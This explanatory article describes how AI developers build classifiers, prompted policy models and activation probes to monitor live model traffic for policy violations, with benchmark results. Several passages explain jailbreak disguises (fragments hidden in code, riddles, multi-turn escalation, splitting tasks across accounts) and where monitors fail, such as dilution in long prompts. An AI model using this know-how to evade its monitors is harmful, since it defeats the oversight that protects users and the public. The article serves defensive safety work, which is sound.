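# How AI developers use their own models to monitor live traffic for policy violations

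## How live monitoring is laid out

Companies that offer large AI models to the public, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, publish usage rules and check live conversations for violations. There is too much traffic for staff to read it all, so software does most of the checking. The companies build much of that software from the same models it monitors.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) briefly describes such a system. The company uses Claude models as detectors, some given only instructions and others specially trained. It can run several on one conversation at once, each looking for one kind of harm. Together they have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without adding much computation or interfering with harmless use. A detection can change the answer a user gets, and a pattern of detections can lead to the user losing their account.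 The post gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the system works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a similar system with some different parts.

### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers monitor live traffic partly because training a model to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests consist of attacks, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't show how often refusals fail in ordinary use. It does matter for a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, at least one of ten would succeed nearly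 60% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

Neither company expects to close this gap. OpenAI thinks any model built with deep learning will likely have some universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many forbidden requests. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it called preventing them completely "likely impossible". Its stated goal was to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale, which requires monitoring traffic. A second safeguard is also more useful if it fails in different cases from the first, so OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two.

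Better refusals would do little about harms that no single request reveals. Anthropic gives influence operations as an example of misuse that may show only in aggregate. Such an operation might consist of ten thousand political posts in a folksy voice from invented people, any one of which would be harmless alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence, where a message can look innocent even though the wider run of conversations does not. People carrying out the most sophisticated misuse spread their tasks over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is therefore insufficient.

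Misuse also changes after a model's release, and a developer can adjust a separate classifier in response. Anthropic says it regularly updates its rules and detection methods according to how people use its models. In the clearest published case so far, it made a classifier more permissive. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff could tighten a classifier against a new kind of attack in the same way.

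### The basic terms

A *usage policy* is the developer's published rules on what its models may be used for. OpenAI's, for example, prohibits weapons development and harassment. A *classifier* is a program that scores text, images or internal model activity for a given kind of violation. A malware classifier might give a score of 0.97 out of 1 to a request for a program that locks a company's files and demands a ransom. The *threshold* is the score above which the classifier raises a *flag*. With a threshold of 0.8, the ransom request would be flagged, but a request that scores 0.6 would not. A flag doesn't prove a violation, since a student asking how a famous piece of ransomware spread might also trigger one.

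An example with invented numbers shows how the remaining terms differ. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges in a day, and 400 of them are attempts to get malware. The *base rate*, the share of all traffic that violates policy, is 0.04%. Suppose the classifier flags 1,300 exchanges, of which 300 are real attempts, and misses the other 100 attempts. Its *precision*, the share of flagged exchanges that are violations, is 300 out of 1,300, or about 23%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, is 1,000 out of 999,600, or about 0.1%.

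A classifier can leave 99.9% of harmless exchanges alone and still be wrong in more than three flags out of four, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 2,500 to one. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, reported rates this low at OpenAI, where 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. The same imbalance affected their audits of the people labelling their data. Labellers and auditors could agree almost perfectly just because nearly everything in the sample was harmless.

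Developers choose which mistakes to accept when they set the threshold. Anthropic describes its choice as a "safety margin", meaning the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, and says it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### Three ways to build a classifier on a model

Developers speak loosely of classifiers built on their models, and the phrase covers three quite different constructions.

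The simplest monitor is a *prompted classifier*, a general language model that is given the written policy and a conversation and outputs whether the conversation breaks the policy. It needs no special training, and developers can change the rule by editing the policy. Each check is expensive, though, because it runs a capable model over the whole conversation.

A *fine-tuned classifier* is usually a smaller model from the same family as the model it guards. The developer trains a language model further on labelled examples until it outputs a violation score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built classifiers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and later Haiku 4.5 to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. These classifiers are separate programs from Opus 4 and receive only the text that goes into and comes out of it.

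An *activation probe* is a very small classifier that scores the numbers a model computes at each step as it writes, rather than the text itself. Because the probe reuses work the running model has already done, it adds almost no computation. Each probe is tied to one model because the patterns in these numbers differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model.

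Working systems mix these kinds. OpenAI's "safety reasoner" is specially trained for the job and also sorts answers into a taxonomy of threats, so it falls somewhere between the first two. Some detection uses no language model. Anthropic, for example, compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

Developers introduced these methods over about four years. Markov and colleagues trained their 2022 classifier on examples labelled by hand, many of them from OpenAI's own traffic. That August, OpenAI gave outside developers free access to "GPT-based classifiers", as it called them in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). A year later, OpenAI described in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) how GPT-4 could read a policy and label content directly from it. OpenAI said this shortened policy revision cycles from months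 to hours, and that GPT-4's labels could be used to train a much smaller model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers generated artificial training examples from written rules and trained classifiers on those. Later in 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reasons from a policy supplied to it. Hand-labelling is still useful, however, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better than this model.

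### One request, from prompt to appeal

When a user asks Claude for, say, a program that copies itself across an office network and encrypts every file it finds, classifiers score the request as it comes in. If one of them flags it as likely malware, Anthropic can steer the reply away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that tells the model how to behave. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic blocks the reply altogether. Fable 5 added a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers instead and the user is notified. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless.

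The user might disguise the request. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of code and told the model to reassemble and answer it. A check on the prompt alone can miss this, but the fragments often come together in the model's answer. They therefore use an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the user's request. It scores the answer a batch of tokens at a time as the model produces it, so the system can cut off a bad answer partway through.

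OpenAI also intervenes mid-answer, using a different mechanism. For its higher-risk uses, OpenAI uses probes to monitor Astra's internal activity as it writes. When the pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then either resumes or ends there. A fast classifier also scans messages in all conversations, only to detect whether they concern biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It sends those that do to the safety reasoner, which blocks answers it judges high-risk. These systems cover only those two areas. For other content in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company scans prompts, answers and uploads with automated tools such as an internal version of its moderation classifiers, and a detection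 typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply.

Once the answer has been sent, developers can use slower analysis because the user is no longer waiting. In 2025, Anthropic was planning to supplement its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Suppose the user had instead spread the requests over three days, asking for a file-copying routine on Monday, an encryption routine on Tuesday and a politely worded payment demand on Wednesday. No single request would necessarily raise a flag, but the three summaries together might. Anthropic's investigators also use other evidence, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity or reports from outside the company.

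Steering, fallback and blocking all happen before any human review, which does not take place in every case. The published accounts differ on how much people see after that. In April 2026, writing mainly about violence, OpenAI said that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. According to the Astra document, which covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and "in certain cases" to manual review. Both can be true of different harms, but someone who read only the April statement could overestimate how likely a flagged account is to get human review. A reviewer might find, for example, that the person asking about self-spreading programs works for a security firm testing a client's network. For large business customers with confidential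 data, Anthropic is introducing an option to send flags to the customer's own staff, with no review by Anthropic employees required.

If the developer confirms the violation, it acts on the user's account rather than just the conversation. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts. For cyber and biological risks, OpenAI may watch an account more closely, block more of its requests or withdraw particular capabilities before it suspends or bans the user. OpenAI also notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to other people. Users can appeal a decision they think is wrong, and OpenAI then reviews it.

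## Models that judge conversations against a written policy

A monitoring system has to apply a usage policy written for people to each conversation. A prompted classifier is given the policy text with every check, while a fine-tuned classifier learns the policy beforehand from examples. OpenAI has described its prompted classifiers in some detail, and Anthropic its fine-tuned ones.

### One clause and one borderline request

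Suppose a policy forbids using the model to write reviews presented as real customers' experiences, but allows sample text for a design if it is clearly a placeholder. A user writes, "My café opens next week. Write five short customer reviews for the website."

The café has no customers yet, so any review would be made up, and the website is public, which suggests a violation. But web designers often fill pages with dummy text, and this user may plan to replace it later. A prompted classifier would receive the rule, the exception and the request, write out similar reasoning, and return a verdict such as "violation, fake-reviews rule, medium confidence". If the user had said two messages earlier that real quotes would replace the samples, the exception would apply and the verdict should change.

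A fine-tuned classifier would return only a number for the same request, say 0.62, and the threshold would determine whether that raises a flag. It would have learned to distinguish fake reviews from harmless mock-ups by training on many labelled examples of each. If the developer later decided to allow sample reviews for any business that hasn't opened yet, it could add a sentence to the prompted classifier's policy that afternoon, but it would have to retrain the fine-tuned classifier on new examples.

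### Putting the policy in the prompt

OpenAI's internal prompted classifier is called Safety Reasoner. In October 2025, OpenAI released an open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the open models can check a user's message, an answer or a whole chat, and they write out their reasoning before giving a conclusion.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, giving it policies and content to label and rewarding it when its verdict matched that of human experts. An ordinary classifier isn't given the policy, so it has to infer the rule from labelled examples. Safety Reasoner has the policy in its prompt, so it can learn from the labels the more general skill of applying whatever policy it receives.

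This is why OpenAI can change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them carefully, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, even though smaller classifiers selected which content Safety Reasoner checked in areas such as biology and self-harm.

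OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few short examples near the boundary. The guide also advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Early testing suggested that the best length is 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words, although the models can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Each additional policy in the prompt makes the verdicts slightly less accurate, so a company with rules on a dozen kinds of harm has to compress them heavily or run several checks.

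The developer also chooses the form of the verdict. The simplest is a 0 or 1. OpenAI prefers a longer form that cites rule numbers and explains the decision in a sentence or two, because asking for reasons makes the model work through the policy more carefully. The guide's sample spam policy also gives every item two labels, one for whether the text is spam and one for whether the user is asking for spam. A request for a sales message with ten links, for example, is not spam but asks for it. Likewise, the café owner's message contains no fake reviews, but the answer to it could.

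Reviewers can't fully rely on these explanations as an audit trail. OpenAI's technical report on the open models warns that their reasoning can include invented material, such as language that isn't in the policy they were given. Reviewers therefore still have to check that any rule cited in an explanation is in the policy.

### How often the verdict is right

OpenAI tested these models by giving them several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. It also tested them on two public datasets, one from its 2022 moderation research and one called ToxicChat, which contains questions that users asked an open-source chatbot. For these datasets it reported F1, a score that combines precision with recall (the share of real violations that a classifier catches).

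| Model | Correct on every policy | 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking (general model) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on a measure that counts an item as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. If each item involved five policies and the mistakes were independent, a model that was right 88% of the time on each policy would get about this score. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 94% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each item involved, so the score can't show how often Safety Reasoner misjudges a single policy.

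The multi-policy score is more useful for comparing models. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by training gpt-oss-120b further, which raised the multi-policy score by almost 14 points but raised scores on the public datasets by under three points. The extra training seems to have helped mostly with keeping several policies apart.

Real policies also contain exceptions, which cause more trouble. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 1,000 artificial conversations and asked models to name every rule that each conversation broke, usually about six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when the researchers added exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when they rewrote the policies in made-up terminology. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the three figures were 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

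Much of the drop came from having to handle the whole policy at once. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b received one rule at a time, together with the exceptions that affected that rule, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The drawback is that each rule needs its own check, and those policies averaged nearly 29 rules.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why models made mistakes. Some matched keywords without checking who was making a claim, so they could flag a chatbot for endorsing a view it had mentioned in order to reject. Others applied an exception because of one phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. In the café example, a model might apply the exception for design work because of the word "website".

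These scores probably make prompted classifiers look worse than they would in use. Other AI models wrote the conversations, the policies and most of the labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, but some of the classifiers' apparent errors may still be errors in the test. A live monitor also often has to detect only whether a conversation breaks any serious rule. Still, the results support the advice to keep policies short and suggest that a developer shouldn't paste its full usage policy into a prompt and trust the classifier's output.

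Even a model that gives only a yes-or-no verdict can wrongly flag many safe items. In one test of user-defined policies, *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of unsafe items, but only 69.3% of its flags were correct. Together with its overall accuracy of 76.1%, those figures imply that about half of the items were unsafe and that the model flagged roughly four in ten of the safe ones. At that rate, nearly all of its flags on live traffic would be false, because violations there are rare.

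### Training the policy into a classifier

Most of the work on a fine-tuned classifier comes before deployment. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, starts from a written list of harmful and harmless content, which it calls a constitution. The published example covers only chemical weapons. Its harmful side lists broad activities, such as acquiring or producing the chemicals that the international chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly.

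The harmless list is much longer. It includes everyday chemistry, such as that of perfume, batteries and fireworks. Because this classifier targets only chemical weapons, the list also includes other harmful requests, such as making a fake ID. The rest are ordinary requests, some of which seem deliberately worded to resemble harmful ones. For example, the harmful list includes scaling up production and developing release systems, while the harmless list includes scaling up agriculture and developing release systems for a computer program. Examples like these should make a classifier less likely to flag requests for their vocabulary alone.

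The researchers then used language models to turn the lists into training data. A model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out any refusals. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, which taught the classifier to recognise the same meaning in different forms. They also added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors, not from Claude's users. Finally, they fine-tuned a language model on the whole labelled set.

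The researchers got the best results by starting from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training teaches a model to treat certain content as harmful, and they suspected that this interfered with applying the policy. For instance, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this before it can apply a narrower rule.

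Without the examples generated from the harmless list, the classifiers did far worse at stopping jailbreaks, even though the training data still included the general pool of harmless conversations. Including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because the researchers set the threshold to keep false positives below a fixed limit. A classifier that gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions needs a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

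The original design used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the researchers trained it to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}(y, p_t)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate of $y$ after $t$ tokens. The sum penalises the classifier at every position where its estimate is far from $y$. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves the model's general ability to predict text. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in practice, since a single score above the threshold stops the answer permanently.

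A token-by-token classifier could still block an answer too late. The researchers checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts by cutting off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 1.17% of the attempts, harmful information had already appeared.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first-generation classifiers reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. People had spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed. The improved version still wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, compared with 1.5% in an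 easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

Fine-tuned classifiers adapt to new problems through retraining. For example, after someone reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*.

### Which approach works better

Sharma and colleagues compared prompted classifiers with fine-tuned ones. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier in three ways: with instructions alone, with written reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers used the smaller Haiku model, but they blocked more attacks than any of the prompted versions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

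This is good evidence for fine-tuning when the topic is narrow and stable and the developer can generate as many examples as it wants. Similarly, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends the prompted approach in other situations, such as when a harm is new, there are too few examples to train on, or a clear explanation matters more than speed.

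Fine-tuned classifiers perform worst on policies they weren't trained on. Several widely used open models have this problem because their developers built the categories in. Meta's Llama Guard family, for example, used six categories at first and later thirteen, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Google's ShieldGemma also comes with its own definitions. *SafePro* (2026) tested two guard models on unsafe requests for professional work. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9% of them, while the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, given a policy written for the test, detected 50.5%.

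Prompted classifiers can also be hard to make slightly more or less strict. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned classifier that the company Reflection released in November 2026. It reads a request or an answer once and outputs 14 scores, one for each kind of harm, without writing any text. At default settings, it performed about as well on requests as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general model that had the policy in its prompt. When the researchers set every model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

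The difference arises because a model that reasons its way to a conclusion usually gives that conclusion a probability near 0 or 1, even in borderline cases. Its weak and strong flags then have nearly the same score, so raising the threshold discards many real violations along with the mistakes. In the café example, a fine-tuned classifier might give 0.62, but a reasoning model might give 0.99.

The test favored Iris because Reflection wrote the policy, built the test, and trained Iris on that policy. On public datasets, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with the policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris. Reflection designed Iris to sort through stored conversations for review, where a 5% false positive rate might be tolerable. That rate would be far too high for a system that blocks live answers.

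*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a Mistral AI classifier that combines features of both approaches. The developer asks it a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and can change the question at any time. The model writes no reasoning. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.75. To make the model's answer depend on the exact question, Mistral trained it on the same text with different questions. A text about a kidnapping might come with one question about kidnapping, where the right answer is yes, and another about physical violence, where it is no.

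Shieldstral has only 3 billion parameters and was not trained for the policy in Reflection's test. It still came second at detecting harmful answers under the 5% limit, catching 65.7% of them compared with 93.2% for Iris. This suggests that a developer can keep the policy in the prompt and still get scores it can adjust, though less accurately than with a classifier trained for one policy.

### Why the answer has to be read with the request

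Without seeing the request, a classifier can't tell whether the answer "Yes, twice that amount, and leave it overnight" is about bread dough or something dangerous. Anthropic's first design was vulnerable because its answer classifier never received the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get the model to answer in substitute terms or riddles that looked innocent on their own.

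Disguises like these also make the model less capable, which is a drawback for the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two disguises that the researchers tested. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers, since it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

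The exchange classifier removes this blind spot. It first scores the request alone, then updates the score as the answer arrives. It stores its earlier computations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each update. The researchers found that their existing request classifier already worked well in this role, so they didn't need a new training method. In the café owner's case, an exchange classifier could distinguish five reviews marked as sample text from five that claim to come from regular customers, while still taking the owner's stated purpose into account.

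To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to attack both using eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a serious vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design, or about one in every 53,000, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or one in 113,000. Four attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

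The exchange classifier is plausibly the stronger design, but the numbers are small. If the two designs were equally strong and every query were an independent attempt, the exchange classifier would still come out this far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time. A later system that used exchange classifiers built on newer models had 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. That is almost the same rate, so luck is a less likely explanation.

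The comparison also changed more than one thing. The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, though the researchers doubt this mattered much. A more serious problem is that the older design checked answers with a smaller model than the exchange classifier, which was the size of Haiku. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the more capable classifier, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of reading the request and answer together.

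The exchange classifier added security while refusing less traffic than the older design. In its first week of live use, it refused 0.038% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older design. However, computation rose by 50% because the larger model had to process every answer. Anthropic's later production system avoids most of that computation by using a much less demanding activation probe to decide which conversations the exchange classifier checks.

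## Probes that read the model's internal activity

A language model converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then changes the list in turn, and the last layer's output determines the next token. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. Beam, a large model from Reflection, produces 5,120 of them for every token at every layer. They carry information about both the text's meaning and its wording, because the model needs both to write a sensible continuation.

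An activation probe only applies a short formula to numbers the model has already computed, whereas an exchange classifier needs a second language model to read the text and work out again what the conversation is about.

### From activations to a score

The simplest design is the linear probe, which Cunningham and colleagues trained for Claude:

$$p_t = \sigma(W \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and $b$ to get a raw score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the raw score into a probability of harm. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 0.98, and a score of −4 becomes 0.02.

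If a probe read only three activations (2, −1 and 0.5), with weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 2 and a constant of −1, its raw score would be 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 3.5, which converts to a probability of about 0.97. Real probes compute the same kind of sum over thousands of activations.

That sum takes two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of these activations needs about 377,000 operations per token. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B has 4 billion parameters, each used in roughly two operations per token, so running it as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

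Developers find a probe's weights by training it on labelled conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4, researchers joined the activations from all layers into one list and trained the probe to reproduce the scores of a classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model. Training on simple harmful-or-harmless labels instead worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of their training data didn't improve the probe.

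### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

A live probe scores every token, and a single high score can stop the answer, so isolated spikes are a problem. Cunningham and colleagues deal with them during training by averaging the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one, perhaps an alarming word in an innocent sentence, scores 8. That token alone would give a probability above 0.999, but the average of −3.25 gives about 0.04. An answer that explains something dangerous should score high for many tokens in a row, so averaging should lower its score only slightly.

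In live use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, blending each new score into a single running number. This has much the same effect, and the system doesn't have to store the last 16 scores for every conversation.

Their other change concerns what the probe learns from conversations that start harmlessly. Two users might both write, "I run a plant nursery and have forty kilos of fertiliser left over." One then asks how to store it through the winter, and the other asks how to build a bomb with it. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so the same opening sentence appears once labelled "harmless" and once labelled "harmful". If every token counts equally, the probe's best prediction for that sentence is 0.5. But the sentence is harmless in both conversations, and a probe that gives 0.5 to ordinary openings is of little use.

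The researchers therefore weight the tokens unequally. With $\bar z_t$ for the averaged raw score and $y$ for the label (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the training loss is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The error term is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and the weights $w_t$ sum to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to the positions with the highest scores. $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favors those positions, and the researchers set it to 1.

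If the bomb conversation is reduced to two positions, and the probe correctly scores the opening −4 and the request 4, then against the label "harmful" the opening has a penalty of 4.02 and the request 0.02. Equal weighting gives an average of 2.02, nearly all of it for correctly treating the opening as harmless. The new loss gives the opening a weight of about 0.0003, so the total drops to 0.02. If the probe wrongly scores the storage question 4 in the winter-storage conversation, equal weighting again gives 2.02, but the new loss gives 4.02 because almost all the weight falls on the false alarm. This higher penalty suits a system in which one false alarm cuts off a harmless answer.

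A harmful conversation that scores low throughout still incurs a large penalty, because the weights always add up to the same total.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than one about a third of Haiku's size. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both improved it most. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

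However, the test used recordings, so nobody was adjusting attacks to get around this particular probe. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the Haiku classifier did.

### Other ways to reuse the model's work

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, tested cheaper alternatives to screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised running costs by about 25%. The researchers trained their detectors on roughly 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. A linear probe with a moving average performed about as well as a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model.

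The researchers also copied the main model's last layer and retrained only the copy as a classifier, so the classifier shares all the earlier layers with the original. This takes more computation than a probe, about 4% of the main model's by their illustrative figure, but it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25%. The partly retrained models did worse than fully trained ones on data like their training set but better on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers attribute this advantage to the larger model underneath.

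A third option is to have the model assess the conversation itself. After Claude answers, Anthropic can append a short instruction asking for this assessment, which takes little extra compute because the stored computation from the conversation is still available. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, at a 1% false positive rate. Unlike a probe, it also gives a type of harm and a one-sentence explanation, but it can run only after the answer is complete.

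### Long prompts and unfamiliar attacks

Google uses probes to detect misuse in live versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), the research behind them, focuses on what happens when live traffic differs from the training data. The probes in the study screen prompts to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by placing a request at the beginning, near the end or at the very end of a large body of code.

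The simplest design, a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks in these long prompts. A harmful request that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average. Using the highest score in the prompt instead avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, and any of them could score high. One probe that used the highest score missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

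As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that passes the activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as the score. Training determines which tokens count most within each run. The table compares this probe with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a prompted classifier.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed: long prompts | Attacks missed: several turns | Attacks missed: AI-written disguises |
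|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of whole prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe with a moving average has strong results in the last three columns, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It therefore caught escalating attacks largely by flagging most long conversations on the subject.

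Google's selected probe handles long inputs well. It is much weaker when an attacker builds up to a harmful request over several turns, or when another AI model has rewritten the request as part of a story. It missed about twice as many of both kinds of attack as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. On a set of known jailbreaks, however, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

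Training on long prompts directly also solved the length problem, but it took about 22 times as much compute. The activations for a million-token prompt take up so much memory that the usual training methods no longer work. Using a better formula for the probe solved the problem with less compute, and the choice of formula mattered far more than which of 100 random starting points the researchers kept.

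The researchers gave each classifier a single error score that counts a false flag on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%, with wide uncertainty. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much, which would give Google a good reason to run it on all traffic and use the language model only for uncertain cases.

### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

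Many people now use models as agents that run commands and edit files for hours. One session can include legitimate work, a harmful request, a refusal and then more legitimate work. If a probe is trained with one label for the whole session, that label doesn't identify which part was the problem.

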